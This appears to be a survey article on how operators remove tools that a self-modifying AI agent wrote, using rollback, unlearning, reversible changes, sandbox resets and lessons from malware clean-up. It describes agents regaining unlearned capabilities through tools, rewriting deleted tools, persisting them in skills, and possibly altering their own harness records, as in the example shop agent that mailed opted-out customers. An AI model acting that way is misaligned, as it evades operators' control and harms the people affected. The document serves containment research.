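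An agent may therefore be able to rebuild a deleted tool from retained logs even after an operator has removed every copy of its code from them. An operator's old logs would probably reveal less than those in this study, because Geng and colleagues could collect new records while the skill was still in use. The average gain was also modest. Still, deleting every mention of the tool's name or code from the logs would not make them safe for the agent to read.

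### When training has put the tool into the weights

If someone trains the model on those logs, some of the capability can move from the library into the weights, where deleting files does not remove it. An operator who kept a copy of the weights from before the training can roll the model back by restoring that copy.

Xu and colleagues give a standard for judging the result, called exact unlearning. Suppose the data used for training since the copy was saved consists of F, which the model should forget, and R, which it should keep. Unlearning is exact if the final weights have the same probability distribution as weights trained on R alone. If the operator wants the model to forget everything since the copy, R is empty and the saved weights meet the standard. Otherwise, the operator has to restore the copy and train it again on R.

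For example, suppose the online shop trains its model on the agent's logs at the end of every month, and the mailer first appears in the logs for March. Restoring the weights from the end of February removes everything the model learned from using the mailer and everything else it learned from March onwards. To recover the rest, the shop has to remove the mailer's traces from the later logs and repeat the training. If the training changed only a small add-on to the model, the shop can detach the add-on and leave the main weights alone.

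Restoring a model's saved weights undoes the effects of training more completely than trying to correct them afterwards. Shao and colleagues' extra safety training did not fully restore a model's safety, whereas going back to its saved weights would have. But the restored model is the same one that wrote the mailer without being trained on it, so restoring weights can achieve behavioural removal at best. Operators who rent access to a model usually can't restore its weights, because the provider controls them.

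Without a saved copy, the alternative is machine unlearning, which changes the current weights to remove something specific. *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) introduced ToolDelete, the first method for removing tools. It is meant for models that learned to use particular tools from training examples, each pairing a request with a suitable response. A developer might remove a tool because it is insecure or out of date, or because of privacy rules. ToolDelete removed selected tools from the weights while preserving the model's use of other tools and its general performance.

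Making a model forget a tool while keeping its general abilities is the right goal if the model only calls tools others have built. But an agent that writes its own tools would presumably keep its ability to program, so it may still be able to write a substitute for a deleted tool it no longer knows how to call.

Unlearned models can also regain what they have lost when they are used as agents. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) describes models that couldn't recall a forgotten answer by themselves but found it once they had tools. The paper's remedy is a second stage of training in simulated environments, which discourages the model from using its tools to look for the forgotten material. This improved forgetting in agents while preserving their other abilities. However, the remedy is closer to what Xu and colleagues call behavioural suppression, because the model has only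 learned not to look for material that its tools can still reach.

The results in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) seem to show the opposite, because giving unlearned models tools lowered their scores on the material they were supposed to forget. But the models also became much worse at things they were supposed to keep. After one method, negative preference optimization, which trains a model away from unwanted answers, the models called their tools far less often, and a model that has stopped searching can easily look like one that has forgotten. When the agents had memory as well as tools, the two models tested behaved differently from each other. Both papers deal with factual knowledge, which an agent can look up. A program may be even easier to recover, because the agent can write it without finding a copy.

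Later training can bring a capability back too. Xu and colleagues conclude from their survey that tests on a model don't establish that a removal will last through later updates. This is a particular problem for an agent that keeps training on its own work. If the shop removes the mailer from the weights and the agent writes another one in April, the April logs will contain the new mailer, and the next round of training will teach it to the model again. The shop would have to filter the logs before every round, looking for both copies of the old mailer and other programs that do the same job.

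## Can an agent's changes to itself be made reversible in advance?

When an operator removes a tool that an agent wrote, usually nobody has planned for the removal. The agent may have overwritten the old state, and there may be no record of what the tool changed. Alternatively, the harness can accept an agent's change to itself only after successfully reversing it in a test.

Most self-modifying agents test whether a change works rather than whether it can be undone. Self-Harness accepts a change if it passes regression tests. *RegenHarness* (2026) describes a similar scheme for robots, which also requires approval before release and keeps earlier versions for rollback. A change can pass regression tests and still destroy the information needed to undo it. A recovery feature doesn't prove that a change is reversible either. Waghmare and Sufi give the example of a closed browser tab that reopens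 with the text of a plain input box but without the contents of a rich-text editor.

An older form of the idea comes from reinforcement learning. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to do a task and a second to return to the starting point. Before the agent takes an action a in state s, the second policy estimates how well it could get back afterwards, and the action goes ahead only if

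Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

Otherwise the second policy takes over. Approval here depends on a learned estimate, which could be wrong. For changes to software, one can carry out the reversal and check the result.

### The four parts of a proposed change

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, do this for changes that an agent makes to its own harness. Each proposal has four parts:

- The change, m, such as a new value for a setting or a new tool.
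- A capture program, w, which runs just before the change and records what the reversal will need.
- A recovery program, u, which uses that record to reverse the change.
- An effect contract, which lists the parts of the harness that the change affects.

If s is the state before the change, the recovery program produces

ŝ = u( m(s), w(s), r )

where r is a receipt for anything the change created while running. A new network connection, for example, has an identifier that the capture program could not have recorded, because the connection did not exist yet.

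To test whether a change can be undone, the verifier starts from s, runs the capture program, makes the change, runs the recovery program and compares the result, ŝ, with s. In the parts the contract covers, it ignores irrelevant details such as file timestamps. Everything else in the modelled harness must match exactly. The verifier also independently observes what the change affects, and rejects the proposal if the contract omits any of those effects. In an audit, it caught all 300 contracts from which the researchers had removed a real effect, and raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones.

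A single round trip proves little, because the recovery program may work only in the state the model wrote it for. The verifier therefore repeats the test from many starting states. In the main experiment, a proposal had to succeed in all ten development states, whose results the model could use for repairs. It was then tested in 40 hidden states, 20 with variations on familiar conditions and 20 with unfamiliar structure, and had to succeed in at least 19 of the 20 in each group. The change itself stayed fixed during repairs, because otherwise the model could have passed by proposing a change that did nothing.

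### A timeout and a filter

Suppose the agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The harness now contains only the new value, with no record of the old one. A recovery program that always writes 30 restores the earlier state only if the timeout was 30 before the change.

| Timeout before | After the change | Recovery that always writes 30 | Recovery that uses the captured record |
|---|---|---|---|
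| 30 | 60 | 30 (correct) | 30 (correct) |
| 45 | 60 | 30 (wrong) | 45 (correct) |
| No such setting | 60 | 30 (wrong) | Setting deleted (correct) |

The last row is the reason the capture program records whether the setting existed as well as its value.

In the second example, the agent adds a filter to the front of a chain of filters to limit how many requests it can make. Every request passes through the chain in order, and the order matters. For instance, a filter that strips out private details can't keep them out of a log if it comes after the filter that writes requests to that log. In some starting states, the chain might already have a filter of the same name in third place, which the new one would replace. Deleting the new filter would then leave the old one missing, and putting the old one back at the front would leave the filters in the wrong order. The capture program therefore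 has to record each filter's position, and the recovery program has to restore it.

When a change affects several parts of the harness, the recovery program reverses the steps in the opposite order, as a saga does.

### Results on 600 tasks

The researchers gave 600 tasks, 100 for each of six kinds of change, to the model gpt-oss-120b and took its first proposal for each task. Of the proposed changes, 281 worked and passed the reversal test, and 122 didn't work. The other 197, or 41% of the 478 that worked, failed the reversal test. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

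| What the task changed | Worked and passed | Did not do the job | Worked but failed reversal | Failures among working changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Tools | 38 | 15 | 47 | 55% |
| Filter chains | 1 | 24 | 75 | 99% |
| Event listeners | 91 | 0 | 9 | 9% |
| Files and connections | 26 | 39 | 35 | 57% |
| Several parts at once | 29 | 40 | 31 | 52% |

The overall 41% reflects an equal mix of tasks, and an agent that mostly adjusted settings would do far better. In the tools row, which matters most here, recovery failed for more than half of the working changes. Some starting states already contained a tool of the same name with a different definition, so the recovery program had to determine whether to delete the new tool or restore the old one.

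The model then had up to four attempts to repair each failed proposal, with feedback from the verifier. On 120 proposals whose recovery the researchers had deliberately broken, this worked well. Depending on the type of feedback, the model repaired 101 to 117 of them. On the 197 natural failures, the same types of feedback rescued none. (Writing new proposals without any feedback rescued six.)

### Missing information or missing operations?

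Repair failed partly because the model had too few operations. The basic set covered settings, prompts, the tool registry and routing, but had no operation for restoring a filter to its position or a file to its earlier contents. To find out how many failures were fixable, Sah and colleagues wrote an ordinary program, with no language model in it, that built a recovery program directly from the code of each change. With the basic operations, it could reverse 48 of the 197 changes. It could reverse 191 with a richer set, which added operations for filter chains, event listeners, files and connections, and for combining steps in order. Sah and colleagues attribute the remaining six to shortcomings in their program, so those changes may be reversible too.

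They then had the model attempt the repairs under four conditions, combining two kinds of feedback with the two sets of operations. General feedback identified the part of the harness where recovery had failed. Detailed feedback added exactly which locations still differed, how they differed, and the order in which the change had acted.

| Feedback and operations | Rescued, of 48 reversible with basic operations | Rescued, of 143 that needed the richer set |
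|---|---|---|
| General, basic | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed, basic | 38 | 0 |
| General, richer | 38 | 142 |
| Detailed, richer | 34 | 133 |

The experiment separates two causes of failure. For the 48 changes, the model had suitable operations but did not know exactly what its recovery had missed, and detailed feedback let it recover from most of them. For the 143, the model lacked the necessary operations, and feedback did not help until they were added. A developer whose agent repeatedly fails to reverse its changes should therefore check whether the harness provides the operations needed to reverse them before trying better prompts.

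With general feedback and the richer operations, gpt-oss-120b rescued 180 of the 197 failures, bringing the total to 461 of the 478 working changes. That success rate depends heavily on the model or its settings. Qwen3.8-27B, tested on 96 of the tasks, also benefited from both detailed feedback and richer operations. But with general feedback and the richer operations, it rescued only 18 of 48 changes in the second group, compared with 47 for gpt-oss-120b. The drop from 142 to 133 with detailed feedback did not appear with Qwen, so it may be specific to the first set-up.

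A stricter test also accepts fewer sound proposals. On 300 new tasks, the researchers varied the number of development states and checked the accepted proposals in 100 hidden states. With two development states, 16.8% of the accepted proposals failed the hidden check. With twenty, none did, but the number of sound proposals accepted fell from 149 to 105. A recovery program that works in 96% of states has only a 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% chance of succeeding twenty times in a row. Wrongly rejecting a change is probably the better error for containment, since it makes the agent somewhat less useful, while a wrongly accepted change may be impossible to remove cleanly.

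### A saved copy often works better

In another test on 300 tasks, EvoUndo's recovery programs did worse than a simpler method. The agent changed its harness, a second, legitimate change followed, and the system had to undo only the first. Restoring a snapshot of the whole harness failed every time because it also erased the second change. The simpler method was a selective snapshot, which saved the old values of only the parts that the first change affected. When the second change was in a different part of the harness, the selective snapshot succeeded in all 300 cases and EvoUndo in 243. When both changes were in the same part, the selective snapshot succeeded in 159 and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the selective snapshot failed.

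So where a harness can store the old state and restore it, as it can with a saved tool's file, it doesn't need a model to write the reversal. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for state that can't simply be copied back, such as an open connection, but they have not shown that it does better there. The admission test is useful either way, because the harness can put a selective snapshot through the same round trip before accepting a change.

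### What the round trip leaves out

These experiments use a model of a harness, with a fixed list of parts. The model does not include outside services or processes that the harness doesn't manage, and Sah and colleagues say that irreversible effects need compensation rather than reversal. In their UndoBench tests, a version of EvoUndo that could not inspect outside services recovered barely more often than plain retry. The verifier also compares only the final state, so it would not detect anything unwanted that a recovery program did and then cleaned up.

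The bulk-email tool would probably pass the test easily. Saving it adds an entry to the tool registry, the capture program records that no such entry existed before, and the recovery program removes the entry. The test doesn't cover the four hundred emails, because they come from using the tool and the round trip covers only its installation. The reminder skill is a later change, and the test with two changes treated later changes as legitimate work to preserve. An undo that met this standard would remove the bulk-email tool but keep the reminder skill, which contains a copy of the tool's code.

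The experiments also did not test whether the agent could regain the capability. The verifier compares states of the harness and does not give the agent a task afterwards. A guaranteed reversal therefore counts as artifact removal, and perhaps as behavioural removal if the operator reverses the change before the agent has built anything on the tool.

### Building the undo into each tool

EvoUndo's test covers the installation of a tool. *CoAgent* (2026) makes the tool's actions reversible too. It is meant to let several agents work on one live system without spoiling each other's work, which sometimes requires undoing an action. Every tool that changes something has one part that saves whatever a reversal will need, one that performs the action, and one that restores the earlier state. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves a copy of its structure and contents, because nothing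 could reconstruct them afterwards.

The agents that do the work can't write these tools themselves and must request them from a separate tool-building agent, which can inspect the live system but not change it. If a tool's effects can't be reversed, as with sending external email or making a payment, the system labels the tool unrecoverable and holds calls to it until all agents earlier in a fixed order have finished.

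This restriction did not make the agents less useful in the reported test. Over 71 tasks involving faults in cloud services, the tool-building agent produced 25 tools, and all 12 that made changes had a working reversal. The restricted agent completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with the same model and free use of the command line, and it was also faster and cheaper. The two agents differed in more than the restriction, though. The tool-building agent examined the system before each task and chose a starting set of tools, which pointed the restricted agent towards likely faults, while the unrestricted agent often explored until it reached its limit of 40 rounds.

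CoAgent deletes the saved material once the agent's session commits its work. This leaves enough time to resolve a conflict between agents, but the online shop's operator discovered the mailer's mistake more than a week later.

### Limiting what a new tool can reach

Another approach is to limit in advance which irreversible actions a new tool can perform. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent writes its tools in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Each tool has to declare the kinds of access it uses, and it can use only permissions that the agent already holds. If the agent loses a permission, the harness stops offering the tools that need it. If the shop's operator withdrew access to the mail service, for example, the agent would no longer see the mailer among its tools.

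L3M also sets an upper limit on how reversible the effects of each kind of access can be, and a tool gets the lowest limit among the kinds it uses. Before a tool edits a file, the harness saves the old contents in Git. Eisenach and colleagues proved that these can be restored byte for byte if Git returns what it stored, but Git eventually discards old copies. Web requests and code sent to another server can't be undone. A tool may still send them without review if a person has approved the destinations beforehand, so an action that skips review isn't necessarily reversible.

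Making changes reversible in advance limits the tools an agent can write. In L3M, an agent-written program can't run shell commands or call a language model, and it must be written in a restricted form of Lean.

A rollback should not restore permissions that the operator has withdrawn. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose that a restored version of an agent should always count as a new one, even if its code is identical to the old version's. It would need new authorization and would not regain spent budgets or revoked permissions. This works only if the agent cannot control the record of permissions and every protected action must be checked against it.

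### Rules that make a reset more complete

A reset misses whatever exists outside the sandbox, so it helps to restrict where an agent can keep anything. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) sets such restrictions for a different reason, to save memory. An agent's sandbox takes up memory even while the agent waits for its model to reply. TenonAgent can discard the sandbox during the wait and build a new one for the next action, but only if the agent loses nothing it needs.

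It discards a sandbox only when four conditions hold:

- The conversation and all records of progress are in a controller outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs as a new process, and no later action depends on a background service, an open connection or a running shell.
- All files that later actions need are in declared folders.
- The action and every process it started have ended, and the controller has recorded the result.

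TenonAgent first blocks new actions and checks these conditions. If any condition fails, it keeps the old sandbox. Otherwise, it copies the declared folders to persistent storage and saves a recovery record that identifies those copies, the completed action and the base environment. It destroys the sandbox only after saving this record. The next sandbox starts from the base image and receives the declared folders.

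These rules give an operator who wants to remove a tool far fewer places to search, because anything that passes from one sandbox to the next has to go through the controller or a declared folder. The shop's daily reminder job could not keep running inside the sandbox after it was replaced, and a list of customer addresses saved outside the declared folders would be lost. But TenonAgent deliberately preserves the declared folders, so a mailer saved there reappears in each new sandbox.

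When an agent breaks the rules, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox because destroying it could lose useful work. Containment would need a different response, because an operator who suspects an unwanted background process would want to stop the agent and discard the sandbox, even if that work is lost.

### What the restrictions cost

Zhang and colleagues tested live agents on software repair and scientific data analysis. The table gives averages over five runs.

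| | Software repair | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,952.8 | 536.2 |
| Points between actions where all conditions held | 93.4% | 100% |
| Sandboxes discarded | 396.8 | 124.4 |
| Total time spent discarding and rebuilding | 805 seconds | 530 seconds |

That is about two seconds per discarded sandbox in the first case and four in the second. The agents solved about as many tasks with TenonAgent as without it, and finished sooner because memory was scarce. With plenty of memory, rebuilding would mostly slow them down.

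These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how much enforcing the rules would hinder agents, because TenonAgent doesn't make agents follow them. In software repair, the conditions failed at about 129 points per run, and the agents kept their sandboxes and continued working. Some of that work might have failed under a strict ban. Enforcement would probably hinder an agent more if it had to keep a web server running while testing it, or if it built up a long analysis in an open programming session.

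The choice of declared folders matters more when an agent writes its own tools. If the operator declares a folder for order data but none for programs, and keeps saved code out of the controller's records, each new sandbox starts without the agent's tools. The agent must then rewrite even a simple mailer whenever it needs one, and may have to rediscover the mail provider's sending limit each time. A less restrictive option is to keep the programs in a folder the agent can read but not change, and have a person approve each addition. The daily reminder could run from the shop's own scheduler, where staff can see it and switch it off.

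## What does malware removal show about cleaning a compromised system?

An operator who has made none of these arrangements has to clean up after something goes wrong. Owners of infected computers have done this for decades, and security researchers have measured how well it works. They call removing malware and repairing what it changed "remediation". Much of the difficulty comes from persistence, malware's ability to survive restarts and clean-up.

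Someone cleaning a compromised system can either repair it or rebuild it. Repair means finding the malware and its changes, reversing them, and keeping the rest of the system, so anything the search misses stays in place. Rebuilding means erasing the system and reinstalling it from a source the malware could not have altered. This requires no search, but it destroys anything not saved elsewhere. Deleting a tool that an AI agent wrote is a repair, while resetting the agent's sandbox is a rebuild.

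### The case for rebuilding

Jesper Johansson, a security manager at Microsoft, made a classic argument for rebuilding in *Help* (2004), written for people whose systems attackers had already broken into. He concluded that "the only way to clean a compromised system is to flatten and rebuild," where flattening means erasing the disk.

Johansson reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Installing a missing security update closes the gap the attacker used, but by then the attacker has probably opened others. Closing those works only if one finds them all, and a search can miss some. A virus scanner relies on the operating system to list the files, and on a fully compromised machine the attacker may control that list. Reinstalling the operating system over the old one can fail for the same reason, and it leaves other programs unchanged. The machine's logs can't prove that it is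 clean either, because the attacker can edit them.

The one exception was a machine infected only by a known virus that opened no other way in, through a weakness that nobody could have exploited remotely. A scanner was enough to clean it. Most email worms of the time met these conditions because they needed a user to open an attachment. A worm that spread by itself over the network did not, because its arrival showed that the machine had been open to other attackers too.

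Many readers objected that they didn't have enough backups to rebuild from. In a second column, Johansson conceded that restoring a whole system may be excessive for an ordinary virus, and described how to rescue data from a badly compromised system. Staff restore the last trusted backup to an isolated computer, copy the current data there, and list the differences. The owner of each changed item must then confirm the change before it goes into the trusted copy. Staff also start the compromised machine from a separate disk, so that its own software can't misreport which files it holds. The comparison shows what changed, but a person still has to judge whether an intruder changed it.

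The effort of replacing a system is less of an objection for an agent's sandbox, which TenonAgent could replace in seconds. Most of the effort would go into the saved material, such as the skill library and the memory, which corresponds to the data that Johansson's readers wanted to rescue. Reviewing hundreds of saved files one by one could take a long time.

The review is also harder to do well. On an ordinary computer, most documents do nothing by themselves, so replacing the programs removes most of the danger, though Johansson warned that copied data might contain a hidden way back in. An agent may act on any text it reads, so even an openly written note such as "for delays, mail all affected customers in one batch" can direct its actions as a program would.

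### What current guidance recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less absolute than Johansson. Its current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), separates eradication from recovery. Eradication includes deleting malware, disabling accounts the attacker has used, and fixing every weakness the attacker exploited, on all affected machines and services. Recovery returns the systems to normal use. This can mean replacing individual files with clean versions, restoring whole backups or rebuilding the systems, depending on the speed, precision and reliability of each option.

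Nelson and colleagues also ask staff to look for signs of the attack on machines beyond its known targets. They warn that a superficial search can let the incident continue elsewhere unnoticed. Before a restored system goes back into service, staff should check it for signs of compromise and fix the root cause of the incident. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, up from the usual day or two in 2012, when NIST published the previous version of the guidance.

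By this standard, deleting the bulk mailer is a small part of the online shop's cleanup. Staff would also have to deal with the reminder skill, the scheduled job and the mail key, and find out why the agent could email customers who had opted out. If the shop's function for sending a single email never checks the opt-out list, that is the root cause, and any new mailer built on that function will have the same fault.

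### How much does clean-up software remove?

*How Good Are Malware Detectors at Remediating Infected Systems?* (Passerini, Paleari and Martignoni, 2009) tested six top-rated security products on infected computers. The products often failed to remove all the effects of an infection. None of the six reversed every change, according to *Review of the Detection of Intrusions and Malware & Vulnerability Assessment* (Apel and Meier, 2009), a report on the conference where Passerini presented the work. One attendee objected that the researchers had tested command-line versions, which often have fewer clean-up functions than the versions most people use. Ordinary users may therefore have had better results.

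Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives publishes malware removal test* (2009) reports on a separate test of 16 products against ten infections, all from computers that people had brought in for repair. Here too, many of the products struggled to remove every trace. The sample was small and the testers had chosen the infections for their variety, so the result doesn't show how often a typical clean-up failed.

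Passerini's team and several other researchers then tried to improve malware removal. *Automatic Generation of Remediation Procedures for Malware Infections* (2010), by Paleari, Martignoni and colleagues, describes software that writes a clean-up program for a particular piece of malware. That program can clean computers where nobody observed the infection.

The software runs the malware three times in each of five test environments and records what it changes. Malware often varies details such as the names of the files it creates, so the software compares the runs and works out a pattern that covers the variations. It then produces a program that searches a computer for anything that fits the pattern, removes what the malware added, and repairs altered operating-system files from known clean copies. This program will miss some of the malware's files if the pattern is too narrow and delete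 harmless files if it is too broad.

Paleari and colleagues tested clean-up programs for about 200 pieces of malware, running each program in 25 new environments. The programs reversed 98% of the harmful effects, and only one of them removed anything harmless. For the most important files, those containing programs the malware can run, the success rate was over 99%, compared with 82% for the best of three commercial products. (The paper's introduction gives 82% for all effects, but the detailed results apply it only to these files.) Most of the files and settings the programs missed were ones the malware had not touched while under observation. The programs also could not restore personal documents that the malware had changed or deleted, because they had no clean copies.

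A clean-up can reverse 98% of changes and still leave a dangerous system. In the paper's main example, missing one change out of four would leave the computer's internet traffic open to hijacking. If a clean-up reverses each change with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it reverses all n is

pⁿ

With four changes, this gives 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% for the generated programs and 0.82⁴ ≈ 45% for a product that reverses 82%. With ten changes, one for each place the bulk-email tool might leave traces, even the 98% rate gives 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%. Real changes are not independent, because software that recognizes a piece of malware will often reverse several of its changes together, so the chance of a complete clean-up may be higher than these figures. It can still be well below the success rate for individual changes.

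Commercial products did better in later tests. AV-TEST's *Here is how security suites repair your system after a malware attack* (2016) describes four rounds of repair tests on seven products. In a 2018 test, AV-TEST compared each cleaned Windows system bit for bit with a clean reference copy and judged that all but one of the security suites had done an excellent job. It counted harmless leftover files separately from components that were still active. The same distinction is useful for agents, because after a mailer is deleted, an index entry that points to it is harmless, but a reminder skill with its own copy of the mailer's code is still active.

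### Websites that attackers hijack again

A clean-up that removes every visible change may still leave the attacker's way in open. In *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), Li, Ho and colleagues studied 760,935 incidents between July 2014 and June 2015 in which attackers had taken over a legitimate website. Google had detected them with two systems, Safe Browsing, which looks for pages that try to infect visitors' computers, and Search Quality, which looks for scams and pages that manipulate search results. Google warned visitors, contacted some site operators directly, and later rescanned the pages to check whether the harmful content was gone.

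By the end of the study, 59.5% of the sites were clean. About 80% of the operators who asked Google to recheck their sites passed the first time, but the check looked only for symptoms. More than 12% of cleaned sites were hijacked again within 30 days. The rate was 6.0% for sites flagged by Safe Browsing and 22.3% for those flagged by Search Quality. Of the sites hijacked again, over 10% in the first group and over 20% in the second were hijacked within a day of being cleaned.

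Li and colleagues conclude that many operators had removed the symptoms without fixing the cause, such as outdated software, a stolen password or a hidden way back in. The quick reinfections fit this explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers couldn't see what the operators had done or tell whether the same weakness was behind both attacks. Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the length of the first infection had almost no correlation (0.07) with whether the site was infected again. The recurrence rates cover only attacks that Google detected, so the true rates may be higher.

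Operators didn't generally get faster at clean-up with practice. Among sites with several incidents, 52.7% tended to take longer with each clean-up, and 36.1% got faster. Li and colleagues couldn't determine whether later infections were harder to remove.

Passing Google's check is comparable to removing an agent's artifact. The harmful pages are gone, as the mailer's file would be, but the check doesn't cover whatever allowed them to appear.

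### Home devices where a restart was enough

Simple measures can work well against malware that doesn't persist. Mirai takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras, routers and storage units, and a restart normally removes it. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues followed 220 customers of a European internet provider who had Mirai on a device at home.

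In a randomized trial, the provider put some customers in quarantine, where they could reach only 41 approved websites and saw instructions for cleaning their devices. It only emailed the instructions to others, and told a control group nothing for 14 days. An earlier study without random assignment followed 97 customers in quarantine with less specific instructions. A customer counted as clean only if the infection was gone within 14 days and did not reappear in the next 21.

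| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine with improved instructions (trial) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (trial) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing (trial) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine with standard instructions (earlier study) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |

Quarantine clearly helped, and email made no detectable difference. But about three quarters of the control group got rid of the malware without being told they had it, probably because people switch devices off or unplug them. The provider's business customers also received no message, and only 58% of them got rid of it. This fits the explanation, because businesses tend to leave their equipment running.

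A restart doesn't stop the malware from coming back. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices in a laboratory, and restarting them stopped the malware on all seven. When they reconnected the devices to the internet without changing anything else, six were reinfected, after an average of 2 to 47 minutes depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after each failed attempt.

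The customers did much better than the laboratory devices. Of the 97 in the earlier study, only five had another infection within five months. Many had done more than restart a device. Among 60 customers who remembered reading the instructions, 22 said they had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset something. They didn't always understand the problem. About a third of the quarantined customers reported running a virus scanner on their computer, which could not have cleaned a camera. Those who ran a scanner took longer than the others, but about 90% of them were also clean within two weeks.

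These actions don't explain why most of the control group also stayed clean. Its members received a message after 14 days, which may have helped some of them during the next 21 days. But customers of the provider's cheaper brand, who received no message, had the same rate of 74%. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

Disconnecting a device works even if its owner never learns what was on it. Similarly, the shop can withdraw the agent's access to the mail service without first finding every copy of the mailer. Restarting a device but leaving it exposed is more like resetting a sandbox and giving the agent the same task again.

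A restart also stops being enough once malware can survive it. In the laboratory, one device still had the malware's file in permanent storage after the restart, although the malware was not running. Çetin and colleagues expected clean-up rates to fall as attackers found ways for malware to survive restarts, and saw early signs of this. In the worst cases, even a rebuild is not enough. Nelson and colleagues say that if an attacker is highly sophisticated and nobody knows everything they did, defenders may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system.

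An agent in a properly isolated sandbox shouldn't be able to alter the hardware. The closest equivalent to hardware is the model's weights, which stay the same when an operator rebuilds the software around them. OpenAI replaced the weights when it started a new training run after its model had reached the internet.

### Trivy and the credentials that still worked

Rebuilding a machine does little good if the attacker can still log in. In 2026, attackers repeatedly broke into the systems behind Trivy, a free Aqua Security program that checks software for security problems, according to the company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

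| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers obtained a credential with wide access to the project's automated systems |
| 1 March | The Trivy team disclosed the breach and replaced its credentials, but missed some |
| 19 March | The attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy |
| 22 March | After the team had removed it, the attackers got back in, published two more malicious versions and made some of the company's internal code public |

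The speed of the credential replacement may have mattered as well as its coverage. Mondoo, a security company, says the team took a few days to replace the credentials and did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. During those days, an attacker with one working credential could have used it to steal the new ones. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, also attributes the 19 March attack to this gap in an alert. Aqua Security says only that some credentials were still valid. The two explanations are compatible, and either way the first clean-up left the attackers with access.

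Removing the malicious files was quick by comparison. Aqua Security says it contained the 19 March attack within about three hours, although it lists one affected component as potentially compromised until early the next morning. But the malicious version was designed to steal credentials from the machines that ran it, so Aqua Security told users to replace every credential those machines could reach. Other organizations therefore faced the same clean-up.

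Aqua Security found no sign that the attack had affected its commercial products. It builds them on separate systems with separate credentials, and adds new versions of the free program to them only after a delay and a security review. This is one company's account of its own incident, but the company has little reason to falsely claim that its first clean-up was incomplete.

The safest order for an operator would be to stop the agent, revoke all the old credentials and only then issue new ones, even though everything that depends on the old ones stops working in the meantime. If the shop issues a new mail key while the agent is still running and can read where the harness keeps its keys, the agent gets the new key too.

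### Where the comparison breaks down

People who write malware usually design it to persist, and often to hide. An agent saves a tool so that it can find it again, which makes the first copy much easier for an operator to find than most malware. The exceptions are skills planted by an attacker and agents that can edit their own harness, since such an agent might deliberately or accidentally alter the records an operator relies on. In those cases, Johansson's advice to examine a compromised machine from a separate disk also applies to agents, and it is better to inspect the agent's storage from outside than to ask the agent which tools it has.

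Clean-up software is also easier to write because malware spreads. As Johansson pointed out, many people catch the same worm, and some of them take it apart and publish what they find. Paleari and colleagues could run each piece of malware fifteen times before writing a clean-up program for it. A tool that one agent wrote for one shop may exist nowhere else, so nobody else will have studied it. The operator has to rely on the agent's logs and whatever provenance the harness recorded.

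A larger difference is that malware generally can't redesign itself. Paleari and colleagues' patterns worked because each piece of malware varied only in details such as file names. A pattern based on a deleted mailer might not match the program an agent writes to replace it. An agent is more like a human attacker in this respect, and Johansson considered human attackers a greater worry than any worm. Trivy's attackers adapted to each attempt to remove them.

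But unlike a human attacker, who is determined to get back in, an agent normally rewrites a tool only because a task seems to call for it. An agent that isn't trying to evade the operator may stop when it receives a clear instruction or finds that it lacks permission. The recurrence rates for websites and home devices can't serve as estimates for agents, because those rates depend on how actively attackers look for victims. How soon an agent's tool returns depends on the agent's work, so the mailer might be back within an hour or not until the next delivery problem.

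Rebuilding an ordinary computer also leaves the malware's author outside it, needing a new way in. When an operator rebuilds an agent's system, however, they reinstall the same model that wrote the tool.

The root cause is harder to fix in an agent than in an infected computer. A security update usually closes a gap that the computer's owner has no use for, but an agent's tool can come back because the agent can program, which is often why the operator uses it. The shop needs a narrower fix than removing that ability, such as a limit on how many messages the agent can send in an hour, or an opt-out check inside the mail service.

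## How far back should one roll, and how can one tell that it worked?

With any fix, the operator still has to clean up what the agent has already made. A rollback can do this only if a checkpoint from before the problem began still exists.

Suppose a system makes ten checkpoints a day and keeps the latest 20, so its history covers two days. If a fault appears on the first day and the operator finds it on the fifth, every remaining checkpoint contains it. In general, if a system makes r checkpoints a day and keeps the latest N, the operator can undo only faults they find within N/r days of their appearance.

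### How long systems keep checkpoints

The default limits vary a great deal, according to Wu and colleagues.

| System | Checkpoints kept by default |
|---|---|
| Hermes | 20 per project, and 500 MB across all projects |
| CrewAI | The developer can set a maximum |
| LangGraph | No limit |
| Cline | No limit |
| E2B | Every snapshot, until someone deletes it |

Hermes limits its history by number of checkpoints rather than by age, so a busy agent loses old checkpoints sooner. A sample listing in Nous Research's documentation shows three checkpoints from three consecutive minutes, and at that pace 20 would cover about 20 minutes. When the shared store exceeds 500 MB, Hermes drops the oldest checkpoint of each project in turn, but leaves every project at least one. Checkpoints exclude files over 10 MB.

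By default, Hermes deletes a project's checkpoints once the project has been idle for seven days. The shop's operator took more than a week to notice the mailer's mistake, so if the agent had done nothing else in that project in the meantime, there might have been no checkpoint left to restore.

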